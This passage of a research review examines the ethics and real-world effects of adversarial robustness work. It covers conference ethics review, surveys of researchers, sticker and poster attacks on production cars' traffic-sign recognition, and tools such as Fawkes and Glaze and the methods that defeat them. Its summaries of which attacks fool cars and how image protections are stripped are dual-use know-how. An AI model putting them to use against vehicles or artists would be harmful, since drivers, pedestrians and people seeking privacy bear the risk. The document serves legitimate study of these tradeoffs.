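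When the concern is misuse, new wording is sometimes the right response. If a reviewer objects that a robust face recogniser would help the police track demonstrators, no further experiment would remove the danger. The authors can describe the danger, limit who gets the trained model, or give up the project. The study would code describing the danger as mainly rhetorical, although the conference forms ask for it. Reviewers can also be mistaken, and authors who ignore a mistaken flag have done nothing wrong.

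Nishi and colleagues write that narrower claims, clearer limitations and safer release plans are worth having. A carmaker choosing a defence benefits if the authors now admit that it resists only faint changes to pixels. A release plan can do more, since it determines who gets a working system. Overall, flags seem to improve some papers but rarely lead authors who resubmit to visibly change the direction of their research.

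### What authors think while they write

Only a small minority of authors have papers flagged, but in 2020 every NeurIPS author had to write a broader impact statement. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) asked researchers how they had approached the task. Both worked at Element AI, a Canadian AI company, and circulated an anonymous questionnaire through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. Fifty people replied, of whom 37 had submitted a paper. Because the sample was small and self-selected, it can illustrate attitudes without establishing how common they were.

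Most of the 37 authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half did not find it challenging. Thirty-one wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help. Two hours is too little time to find out who buys face recognition or how often people try to evade it.

The authors also saw little reason to spend longer. More than three-quarters believed the statement played no part in the decision on their paper, and almost 90% were unsure how reviewers would judge it. Most of those who had spent under an hour had their papers accepted.

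Opinions of the requirement ranged from respect to contempt. One respondent said that it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research", while another remarked that people who like writing fiction write novels. Of the 50 respondents, 56% thought that "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the task. Theorists often found the task speculative, and others felt unqualified to do it. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples of good statements.

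One respondent warned that examples could lead authors to take "inspiration" from earlier papers until the statements became a formality. In interviews for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, held from April 2025 to January 2026, two junior security researchers admitted that they copied ethics text from other papers or had a language model write it. One senior researcher compared strict rules on ethics sections to strict password rules, which led people to reuse weak passwords.

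Yet more than half of the 20 people in the same interviews said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research. One recalled thinking harder about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that reflection as a baseline for new papers. That conference had just become the first of the four leading security conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. This is one person's recollection, but it is direct evidence that a compulsory section can influence later work.

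Authors can also think carefully and still write a thin statement. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues about consulting network operators, lawyers and senior colleagues before scanning large parts of the internet. The team found that published papers seldom include such reasoning, perhaps because authors lack the space or incentive to include it. When authors do write it down, as the InstructGPT team did when comparing ways to release a model, readers can check the argument and disagree with it.

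### Why researchers rarely look ahead

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities who did applied work in fields including computer vision, robotics, security and language technology. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had already experienced such consequences after testing or releasing something. Yet none routinely looked for them in advance. Ten said they spent too little time considering them, and four said they spent none.

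Several researchers said they had good intentions. One professor of language technology said her research aimed to mitigate an existing problem, so it made little sense to worry about negative consequences. A robustness researcher could make the same argument, which is close to claiming that nobody can misuse a defence. Others thought their prototypes were too obscure for anyone to misuse.

Some interviewees relied on their university's ethics board, although US federal rules bar such boards from weighing the wider effects of research on society. Interviewees also said that academia rewards fast publication and that stopping to think about consequences felt like extra work. Junior researchers often left the matter to their supervisors, while some new faculty members felt no better prepared than their students.

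One interviewee had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The researcher neither anticipated this nor reacted to it, and accepted it because that was "kind of why they were funding us". The funder was also the operator, and the system presumably did what the funder wanted. Better guidance on predicting consequences would not have solved the problem, because the interviewee already had enough information about the likely use.

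Consequences that had already occurred had more influence. Thirteen of the 18 said such an experience had affected later decisions, for example by leading them to adjust a project, choose a new topic or drop an idea. After one team put a language system online, members of the public sent it more than a million adversarial examples, and the researchers spent nights repairing it and published a disclaimer. Researchers who develop a defence can expect less feedback of this kind. A protester identified by a camera that uses the defence will rarely learn who developed it, and so can rarely complain to them.

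Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, found a similar gap among people who work on language technology. Of the 48 who completed their 2022 survey, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The survey used "dual use" to mean something closer to misuse. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8% said they took no steps. The most common precaution, reported by 22.7%, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to abuse.

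Some of these respondents did think about operators. One described asking how a corporation or government could use the work "to surveil people", and surveillance was among the harms respondents named most often. Researchers can recognise this danger when asked about it directly, even though impact statements seldom mention it. But only 48 of the 256 people who opened the survey finished it, and they may have cared more about the subject than most.

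### Whom researchers hold responsible

A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covers AI as a whole. In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 replies. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team warns that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. More than three-quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

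The team asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and sorted the free-text answers into categories. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%). Only 4.0% named performance, a category that includes the failures robustness and reliability research tries to prevent, such as invented facts and limits in accuracy and robustness.

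The categories are less informative about harm from operators. The team defined malicious use as deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public, although one answer it quotes also names armed forces and corporations. There are categories for privacy and the concentration of power but none for government surveillance, so the team could have placed a respondent's fear of a reliable watch-list camera in any of several categories.

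Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, but in nearly a quarter of the free-text answers, respondents blamed how others use AI. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for research and society answers for its uses. A simpler explanation is also possible, since a university researcher who publishes a training method may take "people who create AI systems" to mean the company that builds a product with it.

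Most respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, though the survey did not define the term. Open release makes malicious use, which they feared most, harder to control, but it also reduces the industry control that a majority disliked. An earlier report on the same survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), adds that researchers wanted the public involved downstream rather than upstream. For robustness research, this would mean consulting the subjects of a recognition system only after researchers had made it hard to evade.

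### Proposed repairs

Nishi and colleagues most want conferences to carry ethics flags over when a paper is resubmitted. Authors would confidentially disclose any earlier flag and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the disclosure, without telling the new reviewers about the earlier scores or venue.

Simple arithmetic shows why a concern can vanish between conferences. If one reviewer in four would raise it, the chance that four new reviewers all miss it is

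0.75⁴ = 32%

If only one in ten would raise it, the chance is 66%. The lower rate is plausible, because the study includes only papers on which at least one reviewer raised a concern. An interviewee in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* had seen one leading security conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. But no conference appears to have tested the proposal. Authors could also conceal a flag raised at a conference that doesn't publish its rejected papers, and an unfounded flag would stay attached to a paper until someone dismissed it.

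Another weakness is that reviewers see a project only when its experiments are finished, which earlier review would address. Nishi and colleagues suggest a short ethics submission before the full paper. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) had already proposed that researchers publish their expected results and social effects before starting, and that riskier papers face stricter review. An early reviewer could ask a robustness team why it plans to test on faces or drone footage while the team can still choose other data.

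A service that answered security researchers' questions about the ethics of their papers closed because few people used it. A senior researcher explained that the authors who most need advice may not realise that their work raises an ethical question. Voluntary advice would miss those authors, while compulsory early review would add work for conferences that already struggle to find reviewers. Kaffee and colleagues add that some harms become clear only once a tool exists, so an early check could not replace a later one.

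Criticism might be harder to dismiss if reviewers were better matched to the research they review. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that an American reviewer had objected to a study because the reviewer assumed that students shared rooms, but students at that university did not. In 2025, USENIX Security paired philosophers with technical reviewers on its ethics committee, and two people in the *Reflection, Education, Consistency* interviews said that this worked well. The 20 interviewees rated including outside ethics experts and tailoring guidance to particular research methods at 4.6 out of 5 each. They rated a badge for exemplary ethics sections at 2.45. The interviewers had told them to ignore feasibility, so the ratings measure only how much they liked each idea.

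Do and colleagues propose collecting cases in which research had harmful effects, and letting authors add lessons to papers they have already published. Two of their interviewees had discovered problems after publication but could not amend the paper without retracting it or adding substantial new results. Researchers who published a defence could use such updates to record who has used it.

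## Attack tests on production cars and the safety benefit claimed

Researchers who work on robust perception usually justify it by saying it will make self-driving cars safer. A defence can prevent an accident only if an attack would otherwise fool a moving car's camera system, the rest of the car would act on the mistake, and the resulting manoeuvre would endanger someone. Most researchers measure only whether the attack fools a detector. If fooling the detector doesn't lead the car to do anything dangerous, the defence prevents no accidents and the attack is of little use to a criminal.

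Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and other autonomous vehicles. They warn that fooling one component does not guarantee harm, because the software that combines sensor data, tracks objects and plans a path may filter out the error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete driving system.

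### Published attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test, using production cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025, they borrowed or rented four recent cars from brands popular in the US. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which one they did not test. They call the four cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

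The team tested hiding attacks, in which printed stickers make a recognition system miss a genuine sign. They chose three published methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, because their authors had shown that a printed pattern designed on one model could also fool others. An attacker needs this property because carmakers keep their software secret. None of the original authors had published code, so the team rebuilt the methods. In the original test conditions, the rebuilt versions succeeded about as often as the published ones or more often, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the later results.

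They designed each attack on two public detectors and tried it on every sign function, which gave 30 combinations. For each, they drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park in bright sun. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Function attacked | Combinations tried | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 6 | 0 |
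| C2, stop sign | 6 | 2 |
| C2, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C3, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C4, speed limit | 6 | 0 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models in the original papers. The published rates also didn't predict which attack would do best. RP2 had a published rate of only 18.9%, but one version of it hid the stop sign from C2 on all three drives, as did one version of SIB. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and had already fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in these tests.

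The team drove each combination only three times, so an attack that works on one drive in three would have about a 30% chance of failing every time. But the attacks failed on all 84 drives in the other combinations, so it is unlikely that many of them work that often. The team's estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023 is weaker, because it counts every car sold by all five brands. The team tested only one model from each of four brands, and if the untested car was the Toyota, those four brands account for only about 19%.

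### Spatial memorization

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a design they call spatial memorization, which they found in C2, C3 and C4. It works as follows:

1. The camera system recognises a sign as the car approaches. In the tests, a view lasting one second was enough.
2. The system stores the type of sign and its location.
3. It keeps this record even if the camera can no longer see the sign.
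4. It clears a stop sign once the car has passed the location. For a speed limit, it displays the new limit at that point, where the limit begins to apply.

To test this, the team parked a car, showed it a sign for one second, hid the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds. C1 lost it within 20 seconds, the shortest wait the team tried.

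A hiding attack on a car with this design must therefore work during the whole approach, because the system stores the sign in memory if it detects it for even one second. An attack that makes the system report a sign that isn't there only has to work for one second.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, can recognise a sign from 40 metres away and needs one second to store it. The approach then contains four stretches of road in which the car could store the sign. If a hiding attack works on 80% of attempts in each stretch, its chance of lasting through all four is

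0.8⁴ = 41%

A false sign that works on only 20% of attempts in each stretch gets into memory with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

The false sign is more likely than the hiding attack to succeed on the road, even though the hiding attack looks four times as effective when measured frame by frame.

The team's measure generalises this calculation. Let d be the distance at which the car can first recognise the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to store a sign. The approach then contains m = d/(v × t) stretches. If researchers have measured an attack's success rates f₁ to fₙ over n equal distance ranges, the system-level rates are

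hiding: (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

false sign: 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

The usual model-level measure is the average of f₁ to fₙ. If a hiding attack and a false-sign attack each succeed half the time in each of five stretches, both average 50%. At the system level, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the false-sign attack 96.9%.

Wang and colleagues then printed the attacks on stop signs, tested them outdoors and applied both measures. In the table, the "known model" is the detector the attacker used to design the pattern, and the figures for unfamiliar models are averages over six other detectors.

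| Hiding attack | Known model, average | Known model, system level | Unfamiliar models, average | Unfamiliar models, system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The false-sign version of SIB did far better at the system level, succeeding 87.6% of the time on the known model and 64.2% on unfamiliar ones. Measuring success at the system level also changes the value of technical improvements. One published refinement raised the average success of a false stop sign by about 22%, but raised its system-level success only from 98.2% to 100%. A paper offering such a refinement adds almost nothing to the danger or to what carmakers need to know.

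However, memory can't fully explain the results. Every attack on C1 failed even though it lacks this design, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, has it. The formula also treats each stretch as an independent trial, although the sticker, camera and light stay the same throughout. If success in one stretch makes success in the next more likely, the formula underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed and overestimates how often false signs do.

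### False signs on production cars

A later experiment supports the prediction that false signs are the greater threat. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like logos or street art to people but that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. The team, which included two people who had worked on the study of the four cars, drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times in each arrangement. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing.

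An experimenter in the back seat judged success by watching the display, so the result shows what the cars displayed, not how they moved. A driver on a main road can ignore an absurd speed limit, but a car that adjusts its own speed to signs might brake. The team tested braking only in simulation, where the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten trials and never stopped for the earlier attacks used for comparison. A false sign needs only a moment to enter memory, but the team explains that the detector recognised those earlier attacks too late to affect the car's decision.

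The posters were also more conspicuous than the paper's word "stealthy" might suggest. Although only 21% of 121 people mistook the false stop sign for a real one, just 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

Ma and colleagues conceal the car brands because of vulnerability disclosure, but promise to publish all their code and attack images. Since the posters worked on both cars and on several research detectors, hiding the brand names probably protects the manufacturers more than it protects other road users.

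### Newer driving systems

The rest of a car's software can also make an error worse, so a weak attack result on one component does not prove that the car is safe. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a false object in the data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Attackers find it hard to create one close enough to trigger emergency braking. But if they make a false vehicle appear to move at medium range, the car's software may predict a collision and brake hard.

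Researchers have begun to attack newer systems in which a single model turns camera images into a planned path. Such a system may have no separate memory for signs, so the findings on spatial memorization may not apply. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that, for one such planner, a printed patch raised the share of cases with dangerously little time before a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. The test used recorded drives, not a moving car. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patches shown on a phone screen made a physical test vehicle programmed to go straight follow a planned sequence of directions instead, in both environments tested. These results give carmakers good reason to run their own tests, but they don't measure the risk to a passenger.

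The funding of this work also shows that passengers may not be its only beneficiaries. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), which studies driving systems built on models that process both images and text, acknowledges money from BMW and from a US Army programme on autonomous ground vehicles. Better detection makes a BMW safer for pedestrians, but it could also help an army vehicle detect people who may not want to be seen.

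### Defences tested on vehicles

Researchers have tested few defences on anything close to a complete car. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close, testing a defence that generates a varied set of detectors while the car is driving. Because the detectors keep changing, an attacker can't tune a pattern to one of them. One version runs ten detectors all the time, and the other adds detectors only when an object suddenly disappears from view.

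The team fixed a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and approached it with a camera mounted on a vehicle. The patch fooled the undefended detector every time between eight and four metres from the sign. Over the whole approach, it fooled the continuous version of the defence in 2.5% of frames and the on-demand version in 5.8%. The defence did less well in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, where two attacks that had fooled the ordinary detector in 76% and 72% of frames still fooled the defended versions in 22% to 35%.

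Wu and colleagues tested actual stopping only in simulation. Neither version missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h, but the on-demand version occasionally missed one at 40 km/h. The continuous version processed only 5.4 frames per second on the team's hardware, compared with 66.9 for the ordinary detector.

The defence covers only hiding attacks and, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, does not address false signs. Hiding attacks were the less reliable of the two in the tests on production cars. If a car has spatial memorization, a defence against hiding only has to reveal the sign once, but a defence against false signs must block them during the whole approach. In the four-stretch example, cutting a false sign's success rate in each stretch from 50% to 20% would lower its overall success rate only from 94% to 59%.

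Existing defences against false signs also have serious drawbacks. Ma and colleagues found that one reduced their attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then recognised only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also tested the defence on patterns that hide people. It cut the success rate of one pattern from 68.5% to 17.2% and of another from 58.7% to 8.8%. These results support their claim that the defence generalises, but they are also evidence that the method could help a surveillance camera find someone wearing a pattern to avoid it. DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, part-funded the paper, so a use outside cars is plausible.

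Defenses with mathematical guarantees are further from use in cars. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) builds on a method that covers parts of an image in turn to prove that no patch up to a given size can change the classifier's answer. With traffic signs, the cover often hides the digits or symbol that the classifier needs. Training on partly covered signs raises the share of test images with a proof from 1.7–4.8% to 53.5–60.0%. At least 40% of the images still have no guarantee, and the test did not involve a car.

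The clearest benefit to people inside and outside a full-size vehicle comes from a study without attackers. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) retrained a camera-based steering model on images with artificial rain, glare, blur and other disturbances. They then drove a Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre street with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare or a wet road. The retrained model completed all 12 runs and the original completed one. The team used one car and trained and tested on the same street.

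The same study gives reason to distrust tests on recorded images. None of the five camera disturbances that caused the largest errors on those images were among the five that most often made the car fail.

An older argument connects this kind of benefit to research on attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Searching for the worst case, as an attacker would, may find it. An author can therefore defend research on attacks even if nobody ever attacks a car. But the author would need to show that the failures found this way can also happen by accident, and a carefully optimised sticker bears little resemblance to natural conditions such as bad weather.

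### Ethics of physical tests

Testing an attack on real roads instead of stored images can injure someone. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) criticised the physical tests in seven papers on hats, glasses and clothes that defeat person detectors or face recognition. They excluded attacks on stop signs, but much of their criticism also applies to tests on cars. None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval, and only one mentioned possible harm to participants. Two tested a single person, and the largest known sample was ten people.

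Albert and colleagues worry about people who rely on such results. Advocates had already asked several of the team about using these techniques in dangerous situations, where a shirt that worked for one researcher might fail on another body. Driving research has a similar problem when an attack is tested on only one car. FTE had worked on one commercial car, and readers could not know from that result that it would fail on four others.

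Consent is harder to obtain for a road test than for a study in which volunteers wear patterned shirts, because other drivers and passers-by have not agreed to share a street with a car that researchers are trying to fool. A team that tests only a car may never go before an ethics board, so it has to set many of the precautions itself.

Wang and colleagues kept other people and vehicles off the roof, made sure no attack was visible from public roads, and told all four manufacturers about the results. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests on closed roads in an industrial park, which the researchers had permission to use. One member of the team operated the car, another watched for pedestrians while holding a remote emergency brake, and a third handled the attack equipment. The researchers also gave the companies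 concerned details of the flaw and possible countermeasures.

Such precautions can affect the results. Suppose a car can recognise a sign from 30 metres and needs a second to store it. At the 5 mph of the rooftop test, the approach lasts 13.4 seconds, but at 30 mph it lasts only 2.2. By the team's formula, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each one-second stretch would succeed on 24% of slow approaches and 79% of fast ones. The rooftop test may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. Authors should mention speed when they generalise, though this doesn't justify testing the attacks in traffic. Albert and colleagues want publishers to make researchers state such limits in the introduction and conclusion as well as in the methods.

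Better testing can also help attackers. Albert and colleagues admit in their impact statement that more effective attacks can "work both ways". Manufacturers can learn what to repair from a careful test on production cars, but vandals can learn what to print from the same test. Wang and colleagues warned C2's manufacturer and concealed which model it was, so they gave the manufacturer more information than they gave vandals.

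### What authors can fairly claim

The benefit of a defence and the danger of publishing an attack depend on some of the same quantities. A rough estimate of each is

harm prevented = attempts × chance of affecting the car × harm when it does × share of attacks stopped

harm added = extra attempts due to publication × chance of affecting the car × harm when it does

If the chance of affecting the car is the road figure of 6.67% instead of the laboratory figure of 51.6%, the estimated harm from misuse and the estimated benefit of a defence both fall by a factor of nearly eight. An author can't use the laboratory figure to show that a defence is urgent and the road figure to show that publishing the attack is harmless. A defence that slows the detector or makes it miss genuine signs has the same drawbacks even if the attack is weak, so it becomes harder to justify.

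The 6.67% average can also understate the risk for a particular model of car. Two of the patterns hid the stop sign from C2 on every drive, and an attacker who rented a C2 could find out which ones. The study therefore had a definite benefit and a definite risk for C2's manufacturer and for the people who meet its cars at junctions, even though most of the attacks failed.

Authors who have tested an attack only on stored images can claim to have found a weakness that carmakers should check. Ma and colleagues can claim that false signs reach the displays of two production cars and cause unwanted stops in simulation. Wu and colleagues can claim fewer missed stop signs on a real camera and fewer missed stops in simulation, but they should add that the defence also defeats patterns that hide people. None of them can yet claim fewer accidents, because that would require knowing how often people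 attack cars on the road, which they would have to learn from crash records rather than experiments.

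## Experiments on tools that protect people from recognition and imitation

The political critique of robustness research assumes that people can fool the systems that watch or copy them, so making those systems more robust leaves people worse off. Researchers have measured how far this assumption holds for tools that alter photographs of faces to mislead face recognition, and for tools that alter artworks to stop image generators from copying an artist's style. Other research teams have since defeated the best-known tools of both kinds.

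### How the tools alter pictures

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents software that slightly changes people's photographs before they post them. The software exploits the way many face recognisers match pictures. A recogniser turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and these are usually similar for pictures of the same person. A company collects named photographs from the web and stores their features. When a street camera films a stranger, the recogniser finds the stored picture with the most similar features.

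Fawkes leaves the street camera's picture alone and corrupts the stored ones. For a photograph x of Alice, it picks a picture x_T of someone who looks very different and searches for a change δ:

minimise the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x_T), with the visible size of δ at most ρ

Here Φ computes the features, and the limit ρ keeps the change too faint for people to notice. Suppose the features were a single number, with Alice's real face at 2 and Bob's at 3. Fawkes might move her posted photographs to 9. A camera picture of Alice, still at 2, is then closer to Bob's 3 than to the 9 of her posted photographs, so the recogniser gives Bob's name.

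In the developers' tests, these "cloaks" prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, and every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. A related method in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) cut a recogniser's accuracy on protected people to 8%.

In 2022, the Belgian illustrator Kim Van Deun asked the same University of Chicago laboratory whether Fawkes could protect her drawings, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). It couldn't, so the team built Glaze. People who want to copy an artist's style usually train a public image generator further on a few of the artist's pictures. Glaze makes a version of the artwork in a different style, then looks for faint changes to the original that give it features similar to that version's. In the Glaze Project's example, a model treats a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract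 in the manner of Jackson Pollock. In the developers' own tests, Glaze had a success rate of over 92% in typical conditions and 85% against countermeasures, according to VentureBeat.

Nightshade, from the same team, is designed to damage the generator. It can alter pictures of cats so that a model trained on enough of them produces a chair when asked for a cat. *Nightshade* (2023) states the tool's aim as encouraging AI companies to negotiate licences for training data. Part of the tool's funding came from Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a DARPA programme to make AI harder to deceive.

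By March 2025, people had downloaded Glaze more than 5 million times and Nightshade more than 2 million times.

### Tests on cloaked photographs

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey. They use the field's terms, in which the person who cloaks a photograph is the attacker and the company that identifies them anyway is the defender, so their paper counts as a defence paper. They remark on how odd these terms are.

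They used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. One celebrity at a time cloaked every picture that a company could collect, 70% of the total, and the recogniser then had to name that person in the untouched remainder. The team repeated this with 20 celebrities. A recogniser called WebFace misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time, and the tools raised that to between 55% and 77%. With other recognisers the results were much more mixed:

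| Recogniser | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | LowKey (January 2021) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | protects | protects | protects |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | fails | protects | protects |
| Celeb1M | fails | protects | protects |
| MagFace | fails | protects | fails |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | fails | fails | fails |
| WebFace, retrained against the tools | fails | fails | fails |

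Only the last row involves a deliberate countermeasure. The team ran the public tools on pictures of half the celebrities and trained WebFace to give the cloaked and uncloaked pictures of each person similar features. The retrained recogniser made no more errors on people who used the tools than on anyone else. This is easier than adversarial training, where the attack changes with the model, because a cloak stays the same once the user has posted the picture.

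The other failures required no knowledge of the tools. Fawkes 0.3 protected people only against WebFace, the recogniser its developers had used to design the cloaks. It failed against FaceNet, which dates from 2015, so its users had little protection even when they installed it. The Fawkes developers had reported much better results, perhaps partly because they usually trained a classifier on the cloaked photographs instead of looking for the nearest stored picture, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider more typical of large systems.

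Operators also don't have to give up accuracy to defeat cloaks. They can run their most accurate recogniser first and consult a robust one only when the first is unsure, which happened with fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone. People who use cloaks therefore have little reason to expect that operators will avoid robust recognisers because attacks are too rare to justify the lost accuracy.

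Cloaking can draw attention to the people who use it. A separate program distinguished cloaked pictures from ordinary ones with 99.8% precision and recall, and the team warns that police might single out people who had tried to avoid recognition.

The experiment may understate the tools' protection in some ways and overstate it in others. It used neatly cropped photographs of celebrities, and only one person at a time used a tool, which may have helped the recogniser. But the team counted any wrong top guess as a failure by the recogniser, although police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates.

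### One alteration against every later recogniser

Users alter, or "cloak", a photograph once, before they post it, but anyone who downloads it can keep it for years and try each new recogniser on it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this rules out the usual arms race, in which each side responds to the other's latest move. An operator who finds a way past this year's cloaks can use it on this year's photographs and ignore whatever people post later, because faces change slowly. A recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still identify that person at 30.

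Suppose that each year brings a 20% chance of a recogniser that defeats a given cloak. The chance that the cloak still works after ten years is

0.8¹⁰ = 11%

The 20% is invented, but even a fairly durable cloak has to survive for a long time.

The dates in the table are only weak evidence that cloaks lose their effect over time. MagFace appeared in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP, OpenAI's general model of images and text, came out in the same month as LowKey. The failures show that a cloak may not work on a recogniser its designers did not plan for, whether that recogniser is new or old. Better evidence comes from a side experiment on object recognition, in which the team altered pictures to fool four leading networks from around 2015. The pictures also fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

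Updating the tool doesn't protect old photographs. Fawkes 1.0 alone had completely defeated the Celeb1M recogniser, but when a user cloaked half their pictures with the weaker version 0.3 and half with 1.0, the recogniser was wrong only 6% of the time. A single uncloaked picture among many cloaked ones also removed much of the protection. Shan and colleagues had acknowledged that friends, employers and newspapers post pictures too, and advised users to remove name tags and ask websites to delete photographs. They reported more than 80% protection with half the pictures uncloaked, but only if the user also invented a second identity to confuse the recogniser.

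Disguises that people wear reverse the order of moves, because the operator installs a recogniser first and a protester can then choose glasses or a patterned shirt to fool it. The protester can also change the disguise later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack favours the wearer. Shan and colleagues are less hopeful, since the methods they reviewed require full access to the recogniser and stop working when the operator updates it. They can both be right, since the wearer moves last but often can't test a disguise beforehand without access to the police system.

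### Tests on protected artworks

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the code for IMPRESS, the first published attack on Glaze, and reported several limitations. They objected that its evaluation relied on automatic scores instead of human judges, and that it worked poorly on art by contemporary artists.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) designed the study in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* to meet both objections. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they trained a public image generator on 18 protected pictures and used it to make ten new ones, such as an astronaut riding a horse. Five paid judges then compared each new picture with one from a generator trained on the artist's unprotected work.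 The score was the percentage of judgments that favored the generator trained on protected pictures, so 50% meant the tool gave no protection and a score near 0% meant it worked very well.

The most effective countermeasure is Noisy Upscaling, in which the forger adds random noise to the protected picture and then runs an upscaler, a model that sharpens images and fills in detail. The upscaler's developers trained it on noisy pictures, so it removes the noise and much of the protection. The Glaze developers had tested a version that used JPEG compression instead of noise, but it failed because the upscaler magnified the compression marks.

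With Noisy Upscaling, the median score exceeded 40% for all three tools. It was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones, so the objection about contemporary artists did not hold for this method. The tools still made forgeries worse on average, but by less than ten percentage points.

Hönig and colleagues also report that a forger who picks the best of four methods for each picture beats the generator trained on unprotected art. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the same judges' votes apparently both selected the best picture and scored it. If each method had a 40% chance of winning any vote, and five judges voted independently on each picture, picking the highest scorer every time would give an average of about 62%. Real forgers can also choose among several attempts, but they can do so whether or not the art is protected.

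The score for Glaze without any countermeasure is more important for judging how much protection robustness researchers remove. It was about 30%, whereas the developers' evaluation had implied at most 10%. The teams had used different training scripts, and Hönig and colleagues had taken theirs from a popular public library without trying to get around Glaze. On these figures, well over half of the loss of protection came from an ordinary choice of software, and Noisy Upscaling raised the score by perhaps another ten points.

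*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) describes how people may also weaken a picture's protection without ill will. This can happen through routine processing in a standard editing program whose model differs from the one the protection targets. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) covers intentional removal with general-purpose image models that were not built for that purpose. The paper predicts that these models will keep improving and the threat will grow. General progress in image generation thus gives forgers better tools even if no one publishes another attack on Glaze.

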